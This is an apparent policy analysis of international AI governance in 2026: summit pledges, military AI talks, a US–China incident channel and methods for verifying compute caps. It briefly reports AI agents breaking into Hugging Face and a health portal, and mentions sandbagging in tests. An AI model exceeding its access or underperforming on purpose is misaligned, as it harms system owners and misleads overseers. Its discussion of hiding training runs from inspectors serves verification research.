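On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that provides for outside auditors. It also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

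Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). An official overseeing the accord could put political pressure on a company that refused to let auditors in, but would need a law to force it to admit them. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the companies show the auditors and allow them to publish.

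The accord continues the federal government's preference for voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, Trump had issued an executive order with a voluntary framework for advanced models. A summary by the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), compares the framework to the promises the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Between 2023 and 2026, however, California and New York turned similar promises into law.

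### What foreign governments can check

These laws let a government check companies, but other governments can't use them to check on that government. Under SB 53, California can pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and state agencies and to the federal government, but it has no duty to show them to anyone abroad. An official in Beijing can read an American company's framework on its website, but has no right to see the test results behind it.

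European law reaches further because it covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. The Commission could therefore evaluate an American or Chinese model offered there. It has much less power over a model that a foreign company uses only at home.

The laws also largely leave out governments' own systems, which rival states may most want to check. The AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

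A government that made concessions because of another country's domestic law would also be relying on that country not to change the law. Federal law can override SB 53, and in 2025 Congress considered a ten-year block on state AI laws. If Congress did block these laws, foreign governments could complain but would have no agreement to invoke.

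## What have governments accepted in AI forums?

By late 2026, no AI forum had given one government the right to inspect what another does with AI. Most promises made in these forums have no follow-up procedure. The one treaty that would make its members report to each other had no ratifications as of March 2026.

| Forum | Who accepted the result | Most precise promise | Duty to report | Level of oversight |
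|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley summit**, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Support shared research on the risks of frontier AI | None | None |
| **Seoul summit**, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but didn't sign | Work out thresholds for severe risk, with proposals ready before the Paris summit | None | None |
| **Paris summit**, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused | Set up observatories to study AI's effect on jobs | None | None |
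| **New Delhi summit**, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Create voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools | None | None |
| **Summits on responsible military AI (REAIM)**, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | About 60 states, then 61 without China, then 35 without China or the United States | Keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons (2024) | Share information on national oversight if security allows (2026) | Voluntary self-reporting |
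| **US-led Political Declaration**, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, without China or Russia | Have senior officials oversee high-risk military AI | Release "appropriate information" | Voluntary self-reporting |
| **UN talks on autonomous weapons**, since 2014 | 128 parties to a weapons convention | Develop an instrument within two years (2026) | None yet | None yet |
| **Council of Europe convention**, September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan | Report within two years of joining | Yes, to the other parties | Self-reporting, once in force |
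| **UN Global Dialogue**, July 2026 | Nearly 170 states took part | Meet again in May 2027 | None | None |
| **US–China talks**, 2024 to 2026 | Two governments | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Alerts, with no agreed trigger | Consultation at most |

### What the summits asked of states

At Seoul, ministers said they would work with companies to identify the point at which the risks from a frontier model become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Outsiders could therefore see whether governments had done what they set out to do. The Paris statement contained no shared thresholds, which would have given a future inspector something to compare a model with.

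The companies did better with their own Paris deadline, since about half of them had published or drafted a safety framework by the following month. But each company could write its framework alone, while the governments had to agree on a common text, so the comparison doesn't show that the governments were less sincere.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The statement didn't mention inspections, so neither country could have refused in order to avoid them. A year later in New Delhi, the same US administration endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Neither text would have limited what the United States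 could build, so it probably endorsed one and not the other because of politics and wording.

The summits also encouraged governments to create AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Britain announced its institute at Bletchley, though it grew out of an existing task force, and the United States announced one the same week. In autumn 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

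A British government body examined a model from Anthropic, an American company, with more access than the public had. Nothing else the summits produced comes as close to a check by a foreign state. However, Anthropic volunteered for the test, and the testers measured what the model could do, not whether the American government was keeping a promise. Ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed a network of such bodies in November 2024, but China was not among them.

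### A treaty built on self-reporting

The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to the others on how it applies the convention to public bodies and private companies. The parties jointly decide the format of the reports and can make recommendations.

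An outsider could easily check whether a country had submitted its report, but would find it harder to judge whether the country had done enough, because each party chooses the measures it considers appropriate. For private companies, a party can apply the convention's rules or meet the convention's aims in some other way.

The Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, GRECO, sends experts from other member states to question officials in the country under review, much as FATF does for money laundering. The Council's AI convention has no equivalent body. The parties could use their meetings for a form of peer review, but they are not obliged to send experts to each other's countries.

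The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. So even a complete set of reports would leave out military AI. Parties also wouldn't have to report large training runs, because the convention has no compute threshold.

### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to discuss military uses of AI, which the main summits avoided. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

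Governments may have left partly because the promises became more specific, but three summits are too few to establish this, and the United States changed presidents between the second and third. The commitments in the A Coruña text were also modest. They covered clear chains of command, testing and training, and sharing information about national oversight where this was consistent with security. A ministry that wanted to publish nothing could invoke the security exception.

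The most precise promise in these texts concerned nuclear weapons. An early version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, said humans should stay in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. The final version that November omitted the sentence. The Seoul blueprint restored it in 2024, but China did not endorse the blueprint.

### Two more years on autonomous weapons

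An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

Governments' progress is easiest to see in the tasks they have set their experts. In 2021, a review conference gave the experts ten days in the following year to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Two years later, they were asked to formulate elements of an instrument. They had agreed on such elements by the next review conference, in November 2026, but hadn't decided whether the instrument should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

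That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop the instrument itself and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

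The experts have moved from possible measures to a text that states could one day adopt, but states are no more obliged to accept limits than they were in 2021. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked the conference to launch negotiations on actual rules, and it declined.

The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing the Guardian, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. It lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation looked for wording everyone could accept.

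Counts of the countries that wanted a binding treaty vary a lot. The News International reported nearly 100, and RBC-Ukraine reported more than 100. The Red Cross cited 163 states that had backed a call for "an instrument" in the General Assembly's First Committee a month earlier. That term leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding, which probably explains part of the gap.

RBC-Ukraine reported in September that, before the conference opened, American and Russian delegates had removed from the experts' draft a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. With that requirement, investigators could have asked after an attack who made the check and when. They couldn't have been sure that the person had thought about the decision, but even hostile parties could have agreed on whether anyone had checked, which vaguer phrases about human control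 don't allow.

Arguments about procedure also kept the review conference from examining how well the parties had implemented the existing convention, which disappointed Nakamitsu. The News International reports that Russian objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

A binding protocol in 2028 would not necessarily change the level of oversight. The convention's existing protocols rely on consultation and on states' own reports, and none provides for inspections. If the new protocol did the same, states would be legally bound to respect limits on autonomous weapons, but nobody else could check whether they complied.

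RBC-Ukraine also reports a claim that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is roughly right for restrictions on the weapons themselves, although the parties adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in Geneva that states have negotiated other treaties in 15 months.

### A seat for every country

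The General Assembly created the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. It covers only non-military AI. The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons, so software that recommends targets to a commander or warns of a nuclear attack fits neither forum well.

The first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Clubs such as the G7 had never included most of these governments. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the inclusion of every country as the forum's main attraction.

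The format leaves little room for bargaining. If 170 delegations each spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take eight and a half hours of a two-day meeting. The meeting produces a summary written by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They can report that many delegations wanted something, but the summary doesn't commit anyone to provide it. No government has to approve the wording, so the summary is easy to finish.

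An analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk! found little agreement in the governments' statements on what the problem is. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The governments also said very little about where states should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

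The scholars are more hopeful that access to AI, a recurring theme that suits the UN's work on development, could lead to real commitments. For instance, a rich country could promise poorer ones a stated amount of computing time. Such a promise would pass the test of precision, and the recipients could largely verify it themselves, as a country can when another ships it uranium. But it would expand the use of AI without limiting what developers or armies may build.

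The same resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report for the Dialogue. The report should be relevant to policy but may not tell governments what to do. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

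The panel might affect what governments believe about the danger of AI, which is the belief channel in the earlier model. It can't do much to change the chance of detection, because it reviews existing research and has no right to demand data from a company or a ministry. The Group of Scientific Experts designed and tested a monitoring system for nuclear explosions, but the panel's mandate doesn't include such work for AI.

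The Dialogue has held only one session, so its defenders can reasonably say it is too early to judge. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which states first committed to the Dialogue. Governments would then have an agreed text to return to, as they did after the Helsinki Final Act. But it would be much harder to hold anyone to a list of priorities than to the Act's terms on giving notice of military exercises.

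When asked whether talks with Washington would be enough, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance but is willing to use bilateral talks too (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Military AI and the most advanced models, the two subjects on which rivals have most reason to check each other, have so far come up mainly in the bilateral talks.

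### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president.

Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless affirmed in Peru that November that humans need to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' written accounts. This statement is narrower than the one in the Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and recommended a launch, and a president approved it within minutes, a human would have made the decision, so the launch would be consistent with the Peru statement. It might well breach the blueprint, which also covered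 the actions that inform the decision.

The Peru statement probably changed little in practice. American policy had included human control since at least 2022, and neither country was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine. The statement did put China's position on record, but nobody outside the two command systems can check whether either country maintains human control.

The talks resumed under Donald Trump. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that, after his state visit to China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed the two governments would hold a formal AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says they held the first session during trade talks in the United States that September. Xi then visited Washington, where the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

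| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons, November 2024** | Humans should control the decision to use them | The same |
| **Dialogue, September 2026** | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a term both sides agreed to use | An AI dialogue; China "respects the US side's wording" |
| **Incident channel, September 2026** | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
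| **Next round** | By November | Before the end of November |
| **Human control, November 2026** | No major military operation without a human, as an official said on television | Xi said AI should stay under human control; nothing on weapons |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describe September accounts that differ mainly over the name, while the November accounts differ in substance. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presents human control of AI only as something Xi said the two countries should ensure. On a strict reading, the Chinese text doesn't record any agreement on AI.

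The American version depends on Scott Bessent's television interview. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says nobody had explained what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government had said how anyone would monitor compliance.

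Bessent's wording also allows a great deal of autonomy. He told CNBC that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Suppose a general orders an operation with 500 drones and each drone chooses its own target. A human launched the operation, so the general has kept the promise as Bessent described it. The clause that American and Russian delegates had removed from the Geneva draft would have required someone to check each of the 500 targets.

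The two sets of talks overlapped that week. RBC-Ukraine reports that American delegates in Geneva mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but declined to support a binding treaty. The American government would affirm the principle but not accept a legal rule based on it. China was more open to a protocol in Geneva than its silence on weapons after Shenzhen would suggest.

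### Did the November round take place?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there nine days later and discussed AI, but a conversation between leaders isn't a working session at which specialists compare test methods. It is much less clear that their officials held the promised second round. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor KJZZ's account of the trip mentions one, and neither government is known to have published any results from one.

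The dialogue also depends on the trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men have easy access to their leaders, and regular trade meetings give them chances to discuss AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks, and the two governments had extended their trade truce only two months beyond 10 November. Neither man is in charge of weapons, so their defence ministries would have to carry out any promise about military AI.

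### What the incident channel still needs

The September agreement didn't define an incident, and experts who spoke to VOA differed on what would count. Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

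These definitions would cover different real incidents. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI platform. Triolo's trigger would cover this because the agents entered systems in one of the two countries. Chan's might not, unless the damage was serious enough. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. On a literal reading, Triolo's trigger would not cover that breach because it happened in a third country, although the same agent could have entered a Chinese system next.

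The two governments would also have to decide when the deadline for a warning starts to run. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. If companies had to warn within 72 hours of an attack, the deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. If the 72 hours started only when a company discovered the cause, a company that investigated slowly could wait longer before giving a warning.

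A warning also has to be believable. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks. Suppose an American agent enters a Chinese power company's network and Washington calls to say that it escaped from a test. China would hear the same message if the United States had sent the agent on purpose, so the call is cheap talk, as defined earlier. Washington could make it more convincing by sending records of what the agent did, or by telling the Chinese engineers how to shut it out.

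The more useful such details are, the more they may reveal about how the agent got in and how the company monitors its systems. Triolo said how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance on a short list of facts to send in every case, such as which networks the agent reached, whether it was still running and how to block it.

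The channel also needs people to respond to alerts. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo expected it to need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety bodies. Those staff could handle most alerts, but Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the leaders quickly. Officials would need to know beforehand which cases to escalate.

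Settling all this would make the channel more useful, but it would not make it a form of verification. Each government would still decide what to tell the other, and a company could hide an incident from its own government. China would have evidence of a breach if it later discovered an American agent in its networks that Washington had not reported, but it would have no such evidence if the incident stayed inside an American laboratory.

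### Precision, checking and effect

| Forum | Precise enough to test? | Do other states check? | Signs of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley and Seoul summits** | Only the tasks, such as proposing thresholds | No; institutes test some foreign models with the company's consent | New safety institutes, some already planned; no shared thresholds |
| **Paris and New Delhi summits** | Hardly | No | No known limit on anyone |
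| **REAIM and the Political Declaration** | Mostly not; the nuclear clause comes closest | No | No known weapons programme changed |
| **Talks on autonomous weapons** | The 2028 deadline is; the rules don't exist yet | No | A more developed draft, but no accepted limit |
| **Council of Europe convention** | The duty to report is; the wider duties are less so | Not yet; other parties would receive reports | Too early to tell |
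| **UN Global Dialogue** | It contains no limit to test | No | Too early to tell |
| **US–China talks** | The 2024 nuclear sentence partly; the 2026 promise is not | No | Talks resumed; no known change in military practice |

The column on effect is the least certain, because armies keep their AI programmes secret. A government might have dropped a project after one of these meetings without announcing it, but no state has publicly credited any of these forums with a decision to cancel or delay an AI system. The United States unilaterally tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

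This record also doesn't show how governments would respond to a serious request for inspections, because none of the AI texts they have adopted or refused so far included inspections. The proposals they turned down were mostly statements of principle, a duty to negotiate a treaty and, in one draft, a human check on targets. By contrast, the United States considered and rejected a detailed inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001.

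## Which limits on AI could be verified, and should talks wait for the tools?

Inspectors could use existing methods to begin checking compliance with a cap on large training runs, if governments let them into data centres. They would find it harder to check that companies test their models properly or report every incident. A government would probably never give a rival enough access to its weapons to check that humans control them.

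| Promise | What an outsider could observe | Who could check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on training** | Chips, buildings, electricity use and records of computation | International inspectors or the other government | Chip sales records, site visits and a way to re-run samples of declared work |
| **Testing before release** | Whether a test took place, on which model and with what result | A safety institute or hired testers | The model itself, in a setting where testers can't copy it |
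| **Incident reporting** | Damage outside the company; inside it, only logs and staff accounts | Victims, regulators and journalists | Logs, and staff who are free to talk |
| **Human control of weapons** | Written orders and equipment, and sometimes the aftermath of an attack | Mostly the state's own officials | Weapons software and combat records |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates whether states could verify similar promises today and after five years of serious effort. According to the report, states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, which would cover a training cap and much of testing, but could after those five years. They cannot yet verify promises on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, but might be able to by then. The report rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI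 weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, and think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. The two reports differ mainly in their assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders want a deal badly enough to open their data centres. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which armies and spies use AI chips for secret work and developers can train a model across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency.

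### Weapons, tests and incidents

Two members of an unofficial US–China dialogue have suggested ways to make the promise of human control more precise. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Melanie Sisson's narrower proposal would allow only humans to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure.

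Either proposal would make a breach easier to recognise after the fact, but not much easier to find in advance. A government could show foreign officers a drone console that won't fire until someone presses a button, then remove that step with a software update after they leave. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control of military AI, and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime.

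Testing before release is more promising, because testers examine a particular file. The main risk is that a developer submits a cautious version of its model and releases a more capable one. Testers can guard against this with a hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hashes of the tested and released models match, they are the same model. The developer has to let the testers compute both hashes.

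Developers worry that testers will steal the model. Nvidia already sells chips with a protected mode, called confidential computing, that could restrict them to running code both sides have approved and keep the model's weights hidden. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

They also warn that the science of testing is young. A model might perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list this as an open problem. An outsider could therefore confirm that a developer ran the agreed test and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

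A lack of incident reports could mean either that nothing happened or that somebody hid it. However, the more incidents a company hides, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each hidden incident has an independent 10 per cent chance of being revealed by a victim, a journalist or an employee, a company that hides two a year has a 19 per cent chance of exposure, and one that hides 20 has an 88 per cent chance. Protecting whistleblowers would raise these figures without any new technology, though mainly in countries where employees trust the protection.

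### How to hide a training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict cap on AI training, banning runs above 10²⁴ operations. By the estimates the paper uses, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

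A good AI chip might deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its top speed, because it spends some of its time waiting for data. A run at the cap would therefore need

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips would finish it in 29 days. A government that wanted to cheat could use a smaller site and wait longer, or a larger one and finish sooner. The table combines this arithmetic with power and cooling estimates from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

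| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant that is unusually large for the building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 megawatts | A very large data centre that would be difficult to conceal |

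The times assume that chips work equally well together at any scale, so they understate how long a run would take at the largest sites. Inspectors might never find the small sites. They would easily find the large ones, but a monthly visit could still miss a run that lasts seven hours, so they would need continuous records.

Satellites are good at finding data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above that size in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number to judge from, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody has shown publicly that satellites can reliably detect a cluster of 1,000 chips, which draws about 1 megawatt.

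Inspectors would therefore do better to start by tracing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think inspectors could also trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million untraced, enough for a thousand hidden clusters of a thousand chips each. At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give, the chips for one such cluster would cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies could afford.

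At a declared site, inspectors would check the records of chip use and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. A site with 1,000 chips has 365,000 chip-days a year, and a run at the cap uses about 8 per cent of them. To rule out a violation, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the site's chip-days. If the government split the run equally among ten such sites, it would use only about 0.8 per cent of the chip-days at each.

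Random checks can make up for much of this. If a share *q* of a site's records is false and inspectors test *k* of them, their chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With 38 checks at each of the ten sites, that chance is about 95 per cent, whether the government concentrated the false records at one site or spread them over all ten. This assumes that the records cover all of the chips' time and that a re-run exposes every false record it tests. If so, a government that cheats gains very little by splitting a run among declared sites.

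Splitting a training run among unmonitored sites is far more useful to a cheat. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 top-end chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations. A cheat could link 63 such groups and finish in a month, if the slow connections between them didn't hold up the work. The proposal also requires official approval for runs above 10²² operations, which a single group of 16 chips could pass in 18 days. The chip limit therefore protects the cap much better than it protects the approval requirement.

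A developer could also split the run over time, training a model with 6 × 10²³ operations, which is legal, and then training it with another 6 × 10²³ later. The total breaks the cap, so the rule has to count all the training that went into a model. Fine-tuning raises the same problem, as does distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs.

Better algorithms would weaken the cap without anyone breaking it. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, in three years a run at the cap would match a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations today. To stay equally strict, the cap would have to fall to an eighth of its present level, and 1,000 chips could do that much computation in under four days.

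A higher cap would be easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for 289 days, which even a determined government would struggle to hide. But a cap that high would also permit many more powerful models, so negotiators would have to decide how much danger to accept in return for more certainty.

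### Which tools exist

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check what developers do with AI chips. They call them layers because one might catch a violation that another misses.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Basic features exist, but a state might defeat them |
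| **Network taps** | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
| **Physical sensors** | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work explains all the activity | Researchers still have to solve the analysis |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations confidentially | Governments could start now; results depend on staff loyalty |
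| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Simple, with precedents; people may lie successfully |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three verification layers that rely on people are closest to ready, though the three that rely on equipment could be more exact. Baker and colleagues designed all six layers for AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even a complete system might miss 1,000 chips running for 29 days.

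Scher and Thiergart add some cheaper options, such as estimating a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could reply from somewhere else.

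Another option is to limit the connections between chips. A site could arrange its chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a big model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

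Estimates for more ambitious hardware vary. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least developed. For meters built into chips, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them, or five and a half to eight years in total.

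Ansari reports that software can already recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from a data centre's power and network use. But those results come from cooperative sites, and researchers haven't systematically tested the software on operators who disguise the training.

Harack and colleagues propose a system with two parts. Governments would install simple verification devices in data centres to keep a trustworthy record of what the chips did. They would also build a separate data centre, with hardware and software that both sides had inspected, to re-run samples of the recorded work. Each government could then learn whether the other had followed the rules without seeing the other's model or data. Neither part exists yet at the scale a treaty would need.

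Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have published a detailed design for one such device. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and work as follows:

1. The device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves.
2. The inspecting government receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
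3. An optical splitter lets the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive, so that the device can't secretly send them anything else.
4. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to the trusted data centre.
5. If the data don't produce the same hash, or a re-run gives a different result, the operator has to explain why.

The device would make it hard to send the finished model from a forbidden run out over the building's cables without leaving evidence, but it wouldn't stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus parts. That is very cheap for a government, so cost doesn't explain why so little of this equipment exists.

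### What the safety institutes have tested together

The international network of AI safety institutes has jointly tested models, but not verification equipment. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first exercise, in November 2024, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts that weren't in a text it had been given.

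A larger exercise in 2025 tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili, for problems such as helping with crime and leaking private information. The institutes used both people and AI models to judge the answers, and the human and AI judges sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable. The tested models' safeguards also varied between languages.

Such disagreements between qualified judges over the same answer would matter a great deal under a treaty, because a government whose model failed could blame the judge. The institutes are right to work on this problem before anything depends on the result.

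However, the institutes chose models whose weights anyone can download, so they didn't have to protect a company's secrets or check that it had handed over the right version. China and Russia don't belong to the network, and the institutes have mostly practised with friendly countries, whereas the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban worked with colleagues from the other side of the Cold War.

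### Does verification have to come first?

Some analysts want the United States and China to talk without agreeing to limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before a meeting between Trump and Xi, argues that limits put the countries that obey them at a disadvantage. Countries that obeyed the biological weapons ban didn't know that the Soviet Union had a secret weapons programme. In the 1930s Japan openly left the naval treaties and built the ships it wanted, while its former partners had planned their fleets around the limits. The institute adds that AI has nothing to measure like a warship's tonnage, because a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

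These examples don't fully support the argument. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty required it to give up little. Its fleet was also smaller than the naval treaty allowed for much of the time that treaty was in force. The Soviet programme supports the case for inspections at least as strongly as the case against treaties. Chips are partly comparable to tonnage because inspectors can count them, though a chip count doesn't measure improvements in algorithms.

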